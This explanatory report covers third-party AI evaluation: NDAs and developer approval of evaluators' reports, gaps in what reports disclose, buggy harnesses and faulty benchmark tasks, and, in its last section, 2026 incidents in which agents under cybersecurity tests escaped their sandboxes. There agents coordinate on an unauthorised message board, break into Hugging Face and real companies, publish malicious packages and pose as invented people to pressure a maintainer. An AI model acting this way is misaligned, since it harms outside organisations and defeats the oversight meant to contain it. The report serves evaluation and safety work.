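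Developers can help an evaluator run a better test, as Anthropic concluded after ARC's 2023 audit. But closer collaboration also suits the company, because an evaluator that shares its plans early gives up some independence. The evaluator would reduce this conflict by sharing its general methods before the test and its exact questions only afterwards, if at all, though even a general description may be enough for the developer to prepare.

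### Findings that testers may not pass on

In some tests, the evaluator isn't free to decide what to tell the developer. In its 2023 account of evaluation problems, Anthropic described a pilot in which specialists tested its models for national-security risks. Some of the work required people cleared to see classified information, who may not be allowed to explain their findings to a developer outside a classified setting. The developer then may not fully understand the threat or know how to reduce it.

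Suppose a cleared expert asks a model about a weapon and sees that one of its ten answers contains a classified detail. If the expert tells the developer which answer was right, the expert has confirmed the secret. If the expert reports only that something in the conversation was dangerous, the developer doesn't know which detail mattered, so it may have to block the whole subject, including questions from ordinary chemists, or it may block too little.

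Anthropic warned that a model might produce legally controlled information during testing, and that it was unclear how to protect the testers. It asked for a legal safe harbour so that companies could work with governments and outside evaluators on such tests without legal repercussions. It also suggested a protocol for sharing sensitive findings responsibly.

The need to protect information can become a reason not to test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. But it covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators and law enforcement, whose tests are especially likely to involve state secrets.

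### Who can stop a report

A non-disclosure agreement sets out what an evaluator must keep secret. Some agreements also give the developer a much stronger power, to approve the evaluator's report before publication. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR noted that no other report on its website had required this approval.

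METR employee Lucas Sato later listed some of what the published version left out, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under an NDA that again required OpenAI's approval. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions about safety. According to METR, the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, or lead to any other change it considered a problem. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had become public.

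But METR also acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR's conclusions relied partly on such information, including benchmark scores and incident reports that OpenAI had shared. If METR and OpenAI had disagreed, the informal understanding would have given METR little protection. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

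METR accepted these terms because it thinks it's useful for companies to share technical details without worrying that they will spread, and reasonable for them to check a draft for details included by accident. It also wants to try out different kinds of outside evaluation before anyone builds a formal oversight system, which would add friction.

By then METR had already tried looser terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The process had several steps:

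1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

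The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them the draft as a courtesy and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This let METR publish its conclusion that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust.

However, a company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. The report names four participants, but a fifth could have joined, disliked what METR found and left without the public knowing. The companies could also redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR noted this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without the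 report noting it.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | *Frontier Risk Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Subject | One model from one company | AI agents used inside four companies |
| Approval of the text | OpenAI had to approve it | Companies had no right to approve it |
| Non-public information | OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on it | Each company chose what METR could disclose |
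| Leaving the process | METR describes no such option | Companies could leave silently before approving disclosures |

The stricter terms came a month after the looser ones, so the *Frontier Risk Report* hadn't set a new standard for all of METR's work. The stricter terms applied to a test of a single model around its release, while the report came from a pilot that METR designed as a regular review of whole companies.

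METR faced a pressure that wasn't written into any contract. It wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced both the process and its smaller decisions. It gave the silent exit as one example. It also didn't push back on redactions unless it had a fairly strong reason, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though readers might well want to know which of the four was safest.

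METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments. A commenter on METR's post was harsher, arguing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This fits the pilot, where a company could walk away without public consequences, while METR would have lost the information the project depended on. But there is evidence that METR can still publish criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

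METR's other reviews of Anthropic show a way to protect confidential information without leaving readers entirely uninformed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company provided its draft both with and without redactions, so that a reviewer can judge whether the public version is misleading. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR also discussed what Anthropic had redacted. METR published separate reviews of two versions of that report, explained how its reviews differed, and promised an update if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinions.

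This approach works only if the company lets the reviewer see everything and comment on what is missing. Even then, readers can't see the evidence. After Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October 2026 assessment, the public had to take METR's word for much of what it reported.

### What reports leave out, and why

METR's notes about its contracts are unusual. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They scored how fully each report described the background to its work, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (a comprehensive account). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid and whether they had conflicts of interest.

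Only three of the 20 reports gave any details on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details tended to be about the people who provided a human score for comparison, not the main evaluation team. Seven described the evaluators' resources, such as their level of access, computing power or time. None set out what would make its findings out of date. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a careful evaluation with a brief write-up would also score badly.

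The researchers then interviewed ten experts from companies, nonprofits and government. Confidentiality got in the way here too. Two experts spoke off the record, and the researchers left them out because they couldn't confirm in time for publication what they were allowed to attribute. The remaining eight can suggest reasons for the gaps but can't show how common each reason is.

One interviewee, who develops evaluations at an AI company, blamed a lack of time and a belief that technical details are enough to show a test's quality. The same person found it hard to measure how long an evaluation took when the work was chaotic. Others said thorough testing conflicts with companies' wish to release models quickly. Two interviewees said policymakers often read the reports only at a high level, while the writers mostly assume a technical audience. Evaluators may therefore hear few complaints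 when they leave out who paid them or how long they had.

Hardly any of these reasons involve protecting a secret. An evaluator can usually reveal who paid for the work without revealing anything about the model. Testing dates are more delicate, because they can hint at a release date, but the evaluator can publish them once the model is out. Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a checklist that would accompany an evaluation report or form part of it. It includes questions about how the evaluators were selected, what they were paid and what NDAs they signed. The researchers concede that this would take time that small evaluators may not have. Few rules demand it, either. Of the 21 laws, policies and guidelines they studied, eight required or recommended reporting on integrity, and only two did so for access and resources. (Missing technical settings are a separate problem, which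 makes evaluations harder to repeat.)

Developers also leave things out of reports on their own models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On a scale from 0 to 3 for detail, developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

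Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the comparison. They searched for outside work on each topic, so their collection would rarely include a source that ignored the topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. Comparing developers with their own earlier reports is more informative. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta reported in detail on bias for its early Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

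In ten interviews, people at companies, nonprofits and universities gave some explanations. One company employee said that bias was not a priority and that they downplayed it "given the current political climate". Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. One interviewee said that evaluations often happened only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were required by regulation. Toxic language got more attention because companies saw it as a risk to their reputation.

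Some omissions have more innocent causes. Interviewees said that good tests don't exist for many of these topics and that designing them takes a lot of time. One described how hard it is to work out a model's environmental impact when some computing providers won't even reveal the postal code of their data centres. Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but only the developer can reliably report how much computing power it used or who labelled its data.

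The interviews have limits. All ten people worked in North America or Europe, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and further recommendations. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had contributed to models or evaluations they were analysing. Still, employees had little to gain by admitting that their companies avoid awkward topics, so their remarks are worth taking seriously.

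Developers sometimes publish the missing results later, when they are less useful. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model, when many people had already chosen to use it. To encourage earlier disclosure, Reuel and colleagues suggest standard report templates and legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith. One academic they interviewed wanted governments to work on this with technical experts who don't necessarily come from the companies, so that the industry wouldn't write its own rules.

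## Getting a test to work: software, bugs and faulty tasks

Once an evaluator has a model and an agreement about what it may publish, it needs a test that works. Many tests are public and free to download, but the paper, questions and code that usually make up a published test can each be incomplete or wrong. Someone has to install the code, connect it to the model, work out the settings that the paper leaves out and check that the scores make sense. Even then, some questions may be impossible to answer fairly.

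### Anthropic's early experience

In 2023 Anthropic described the work it took to run a well-known test of social bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which uses multiple-choice questions to cover nine social dimensions. Eight people had built BBQ over six months, which amounted to about two years of work. But Anthropic couldn't find a working public version of the software, so one of its best engineers spent a week implementing and testing it.

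BBQ scores a model's bias from −1 to 1, where 1 means strong bias in line with stereotypes, −1 means strong bias against them, and 0 means no bias. When some of Anthropic's models scored 0, the staff thought they had made progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. A model that answers nothing gets the same 0 as a perfectly fair one. Most teams that borrow a test can't count on having one of its developers on staff to catch such a mistake.

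Anthropic had also tried BIG-bench, a package of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors. Installing it took significant engineering work, and running all the tests in a reasonable time would have meant rewriting it. The staff then found a bug in the package's variant of BBQ and realized they would have to implement BBQ themselves, so they dropped BIG-bench. HELM, a Stanford University project, was less work for Anthropic because the project's researchers ran the tests, but they could take months to evaluate a new model.

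### Sharing the work

Since then, evaluators have started to share more of their software. One example is inspect_evals, a public collection of more than 70 tests that run on Inspect, the UK AISI framework. UK AISI created it with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and volunteers contributed much of the code. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) described their first eight months of maintaining it in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*.

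The volunteers work in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer writes a plan that sets out how the test works, how it scores answers and how the team will verify the result. The project manager and another volunteer review the plan before anyone writes code. The maintainers say copying existing tests needs this much organisation because some of the original code has bugs and many papers don't give the exact model settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

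To check a finished copy of a test, Abbas and colleagues run leading models on part of it and expect scores within 5% of the original results. Larger differences are fairly common, and each needs investigation. Because full runs can be expensive, contributors often test a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the questions.

The maintainers acknowledge that a small sample adds noise. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a model gets 60% of them right. A contributor who runs a correct copy of the test on 50 random questions will get a score more than five percentage points away from 60% nearly half the time. The check can therefore flag correct code as faulty and miss small errors.

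Writing a new test avoids other people's bugs but takes a lot of work. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* describes how a small team wrote 105 university-level maths problems in Spanish, each with a step-by-step solution. The direct costs were only about $2,040, of which $1,750 went on prizes for a problem-writing event and most of the rest on model use. But the team estimated that three full-time people would need three to four months to repeat the work.

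### Where the software goes wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied the problems that users of evaluation software report in public. They collected 19,638 reports from the GitHub pages of 57 open-source packages and found that 16,560 concerned the running of evaluations. They call these packages "evaluation harnesses" and use the term broadly, for software that loads a model and a test, runs them, scores the answers and presents the results. They divided this work into five stages:

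| Stage | What happens | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | The user installs the software and sets up access keys | Outside software that changed or broke (20.1% of reports at this stage), incompatible computers (16.1%) |
| Specification | The software loads the model, the questions and the reference answers or judge | Missing features (32.8%), poor documentation (27.1%) |
| Execution | The model works through the questions | Mishandled memory, processors or connections (61.3% of all such reports arise here) |
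| Assessment | The software scores each answer and combines the scores | Wrong calculations (25.9%), missing checks on data (22.5%) |
| Reporting | The software presents the results | Few tools: 45.6% of packages can build a dashboard, and 8.8% can warn that scores have dropped |

The specification stage, where the software depends on models and data that other people control, accounted for 41.4% of the reports. Nearly half the reports about preparing a model involved remote APIs, with problems such as failed logins, changed addresses and usage limits. About three-quarters of the reports about preparing questions involved loading stored data. In one case, users of a package called LM Eval lost access to a set of legal texts because the site hosting it had changed its settings, although the evaluation code had not changed.

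Across all five stages, missing features caused 24.3% of the reports, poor documentation 20.3% and missing checks on data 17.2%. These problems waste time, but users usually notice them. Wrong calculations caused only 8.3%, or about 1,370 reports, but they are more dangerous because the software runs normally and gives a believable score.

One package's measure of how well a model outlines objects in pictures should have penalised marking too large an area, but the formula left that out. A model that labelled an entire picture "cat" would have got full marks for finding the cat. In LM Eval, a bug gave the small model Llama 3.1 8B almost perfect scores on every summarisation task in one benchmark, and a user noticed only by comparing them with published results. Another user got 61.5% or 7% for the same model on the same trivia test, depending on which of two supported programs ran the model.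 LM Eval's code for BBQ relied on the "unknown" answers always being in certain positions, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers when someone used it on data arranged differently.

Zhao and colleagues counted reports without weighing how serious each one was, and the reports include feature requests and questions as well as bugs. The researchers checked an AI model against their own labels for a sample of 377 reports, then used it to classify most of the full set. The two people who labelled the sample initially agreed on the cause only 78% of the time. The study covers only popular open-source packages, so it can't show how AI companies' private software compares. Errors that nobody notices go unreported, so the share of wrong calculations may well be too low.

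### How a task can be faulty

Even if the software works perfectly, a test can contain bad tasks. Each kind of fault leaves different signs in the results:

| Fault | Effect on the score | How it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | Too low | Several strong models give the same "wrong" answer |
| Unstated requirement | Too low | Sensible solutions fail the same hidden check |
| Missing file | Too low | Every model fails, and transcripts show it searching for the file |
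| Flaky service | Too low, and unstable | Failures bunch together in time, and a rerun often succeeds |
| Leaked solution | Too high | A model passes a nearly impossible task, or gives the answer without doing the work |
| Test that checks too little | Too high | Incomplete solutions pass |

If a test measures a dangerous ability, faults that lower the score can make a model look safer than it is. Faults that raise a test's score can make a model look more useful than it is. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, its overall score may look reasonable even though many individual results are wrong.

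### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard these faults are to remove. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a real software problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. The model changes the code, and hidden tests from the developers' own fix check whether the problem has gone and everything else still works.

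OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original SWE-bench had many bad tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown.

For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), staff ran the company's o3 model 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

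- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, and the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation". A model that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original developers had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three.
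- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones its o3 model had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. But the audit was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass, because o3 would usually have passed them.

OpenAI also found signs of leaked solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so the model apparently remembered this from its training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original solution or exact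 details of the description.

After this audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and two groups reviewed these tasks separately. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

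The audit found the same two kinds of fault as before, along with misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents considered them the main problem in 4.1%. Only the flagged tasks got a full review, so the filter may have missed other faults.

The high scores on SWE-bench Pro are suspicious. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses, memory or copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the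 projects' change history.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but this audit also cast doubt on its models' successes, and the company had to retract its own advice. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, the writer checked the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, mostly for the same reasons. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also counts tests that are too easy. Without those, its two counts come to about 23% and 25%, so the audits roughly agree. The LessWrong writer had reported the faults to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

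### Errors in FrontierMath

Coding tasks taken from real projects were never meant to be used as tests, but problems written for a benchmark can also contain errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, commissioned the problems in FrontierMath from more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that experts had reviewed every problem. A second review of a random sample still found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate they compared to those of other major benchmarks.

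In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were correct, but had people check them before it published new scores. A month later it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch had corrected 135 and removed 12, a total of 42%, leaving 338.

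The rise from 5% in the 2024 estimate to 42% in 2026 suggests that the early reviewers missed many errors. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a reviewer is under pressure to read the supplied solution and agree with it instead of solving the problem independently. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Epoch added problems in between, including the hardest group, and some corrections may have been small.

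Publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that readers will find its faults. The first example problem that Epoch made public contained a nonsensical formula, and apparently nobody had reported it before *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula made no sense, but thought it was too harsh to call the whole problem nonsense.

Correcting the errors raised all models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relayed Epoch's posts. The old scores were therefore less misleading for comparing models than for judging how much maths a model could do.

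Epoch's newer test, FrontierMath Erdos, avoids reference answers. Models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. But the problem itself also has to be translated into Lean correctly, or a model may prove the wrong statement. Of the 68 problems, 50 came already translated from a Google project, and Epoch used AI to translate the other 18. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* says these translations had passed an initial review, but warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

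### Why weak models hide the faults

When Epoch launched FrontierMath in 2024, no model it tested solved more than 2% of the problems. Because models failed so often, a failure on a faulty problem looked no different from a failure on a hard one.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 20 are impossible to pass. A weak model that solves 10% of the sound tasks scores 8, and only 20 of its 92 failures come from broken tasks. Someone who reads ten failed attempts will find about two caused by the test, and may not recognise them, because the model made plenty of mistakes of its own. A strong model that solves 95% of the sound tasks scores 76. Now 20 of its 24 failures come from broken tasks, and anyone who reads a few of them will notice. The strong model's score is also 19 points too low, while the weak model's is only two points too low, so the faults do more damage as models improve. (They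 also make a benchmark appear to run out of room at a score well below 100%.)

Strong models can also help find the faults. OpenAI says it can now use AI to examine descriptions, tests and attempts in far more detail than was practical before, and Epoch relied on AI for its first review. But an AI reviewer may misjudge a problem it fails to solve and blame the test, so it matters that both organisations had people check the results. In OpenAI's case, the engineers found more faults than the AI agents did, so the AI review was, if anything, too cautious about reporting them.

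People also tend to check disappointing results more carefully than good ones. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified when progress slowed, and Anthropic's staff accepted their models' bias score until a colleague questioned it. A team that examines only failures will fix the faults that lower its scores and leave the ones that raise them.

### Checks before trusting a test

A team can start by running the reference solution, which the test's developers consider correct. If it fails, a file may be missing, a service may be down or the scoring code may be wrong. The team should also check that an empty answer fails. Anthropic would have caught its BBQ mistake much sooner if it had first checked how many questions the models were answering.

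Running the reference solution doesn't catch unstated requirements. In the SWE-bench task about diagrams, the original developers' fix passes because it contains the function with the expected name. To find this kind of fault, someone who hasn't seen the solution has to attempt the task using only the description the model gets. If a competent person produces a sensible solution and fails, the task needs repair. This check is quick for a short coding problem, but some maths problems take a specialist several days. A team that can't try every task by hand can start with the ones strong models fail most often.

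Scoring code needs its own tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest scoring the same answers with two independently written programs and investigating any difference. They also suggest checking that the code follows rules any sensible measure should satisfy, such as that a perfect answer never lowers the score. These checks would probably have caught the summarisation bug in LM Eval, which a user found only by chance.

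Then somebody has to read the transcripts. The maintainers of inspect_evals review logs by hand to confirm that a strong model or a person can complete the tasks, and to look for broken tools and cheating. This matters most for agents, because a test may have only a few very different tasks and the agent may fail them all. A score of zero could then mean that the tasks are too hard or that a tool never worked, and the only way to find out is to read the logs. Reading some successful runs too is the best way to find leaked solutions and tests that check too little.

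A test still needs work after it first runs correctly. Abbas and colleagues have to repeat their manual checks whenever someone updates the code, which takes so much time that they want to automate them. Outside data and software can also change without the team touching the test. Zhao and colleagues advise pinning the exact version of everything a test depends on and adding a quick check that stops the run if something has changed.

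## Keeping agents under test away from real systems

Unlike a faulty set of exam questions, a faulty agent test can damage other people's computers as well as produce a wrong score, because an agent acts on whatever it can reach. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI all disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests.

### Why agent tests need isolation

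Evaluators run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what those commands can affect. Sandboxes matter most in cybersecurity tests, because the evaluator tells the agent to break into something and the developer has usually switched off the classifiers that would block such work for customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that these tests favour agents that persist and find ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even very rare behaviour is likely to appear.

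Complete isolation makes a test less realistic, though, because a human attacker can search the web and download software. The UK AISI's *Incident Report* gives this as one reason the institute let agents use the open internet. The other reason was that the agents had to download tools for the task. An agent that can't get a tool it needs may fail, and the evaluator may then underestimate its abilities.

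OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a compromise in which the company had turned off internet access for some tests but let agents install software through a service it ran internally. Every such connection is useful to the agent but also gives it something to attack.

Because test designers fill their fictional companies with convincing details, an agent that strays onto a real company's computers may also have trouble telling that it has left the test.

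### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in the software service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to look for answers to their tasks.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI said this didn't affect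 its customers' data.

OpenAI had warnings, although nobody there knew about the flaws in advance. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the software service down. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

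OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought during many training runs, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident using lessons from it.

The tasks also contributed. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no known solution. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A task that nobody can solve only lowers the score in an ordinary benchmark, but with a persistent agent it can lead the agent to look for answers outside the test.

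### One contractor and four developers

Anthropic started checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 23 July it found signs that its models had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

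All six took place in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli startup that assesses models for the large AI companies. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But Irregular's machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and nobody noticed.

In the most serious case, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so that it was online. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further in. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

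Anthropic's first search also missed a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had skipped. The company then widened the search far beyond its cybersecurity tests, to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged and found nothing else as severe.

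Other clients of Irregular had the same problem. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, an OpenAI model hacked a website that shared its name with a fictional target, and a Meta model also attacked an outside organisation. Google's model hacked three companies in May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google said its model had stopped each time.

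Irregular attributes all of these cases to a single fault in its test environment and says it notified the developers in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, so Anthropic's search of its own records seems to have uncovered the problem for all four clients.

The public found out much more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, Meta and OpenAI followed in August, and Google did so only in September, about seven weeks after Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In early August, Irregular wouldn't say whether the fault had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). For much of that time, outsiders couldn't tell how many of the contractor's clients its mistake had affected.

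### UK AISI's open internet connection

UK AISI deliberately gave the agents it was testing internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, the institute compared an old and a new simulated network, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way.

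The institute identified several mistakes of its own. An error in some of the prompts led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. No prompt told agents to keep away from real people or to use the internet only for tools. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. The prompt error doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs agents with correct instructions did the same kind of thing.

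### How long the attacks went unnoticed

The delay between an attack and its discovery ranged from days to months:

| Test | First known attack on an outside system | Discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's simulated networks | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual network traffic |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym test | 9 July | 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials |
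| Google's model at Irregular | May | Late July | A notice from Irregular |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | January | July and August | A search of old transcripts |

No monitor built to watch the test raised the alarm in any of these cases. UK AISI and OpenAI relied on general security systems, which detected the consequences of the agents' behaviour. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. UK AISI's staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of receiving their alert, so earlier alerts could have prevented much of the activity.

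### What evaluators and developers changed

Anthropic paused cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models by outside testers and, more briefly, its own cybersecurity testing. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By 31 August both kinds of testing had resumed with new protections. In Anthropic's internal tests, a classifier now looks for attempts to escape or reach the internet. If it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person.

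Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before testing starts, have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
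- State in the prompt which targets and actions the test allows.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and stop any run that goes beyond its limits.

Anthropic wants limits on agents under test written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may be false. Its own prompts had included that false statement, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

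OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. UK AISI is adding monitors that can block actions during a run, and it now requires evaluators to justify giving agents internet access. UK AISI and METR are also auditing past tests. METR reported in its August security update that a first scan had found no sign of agents hacking outsiders.

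These changes leave open who is responsible when a developer hires a contractor. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular ran the machines, so each had only part of the information needed to spot the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the internet connection beforehand or read the logs more carefully, and said it would fix the problems "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted that his company made an error, but said the models made things worse by acting in unexpected ways.

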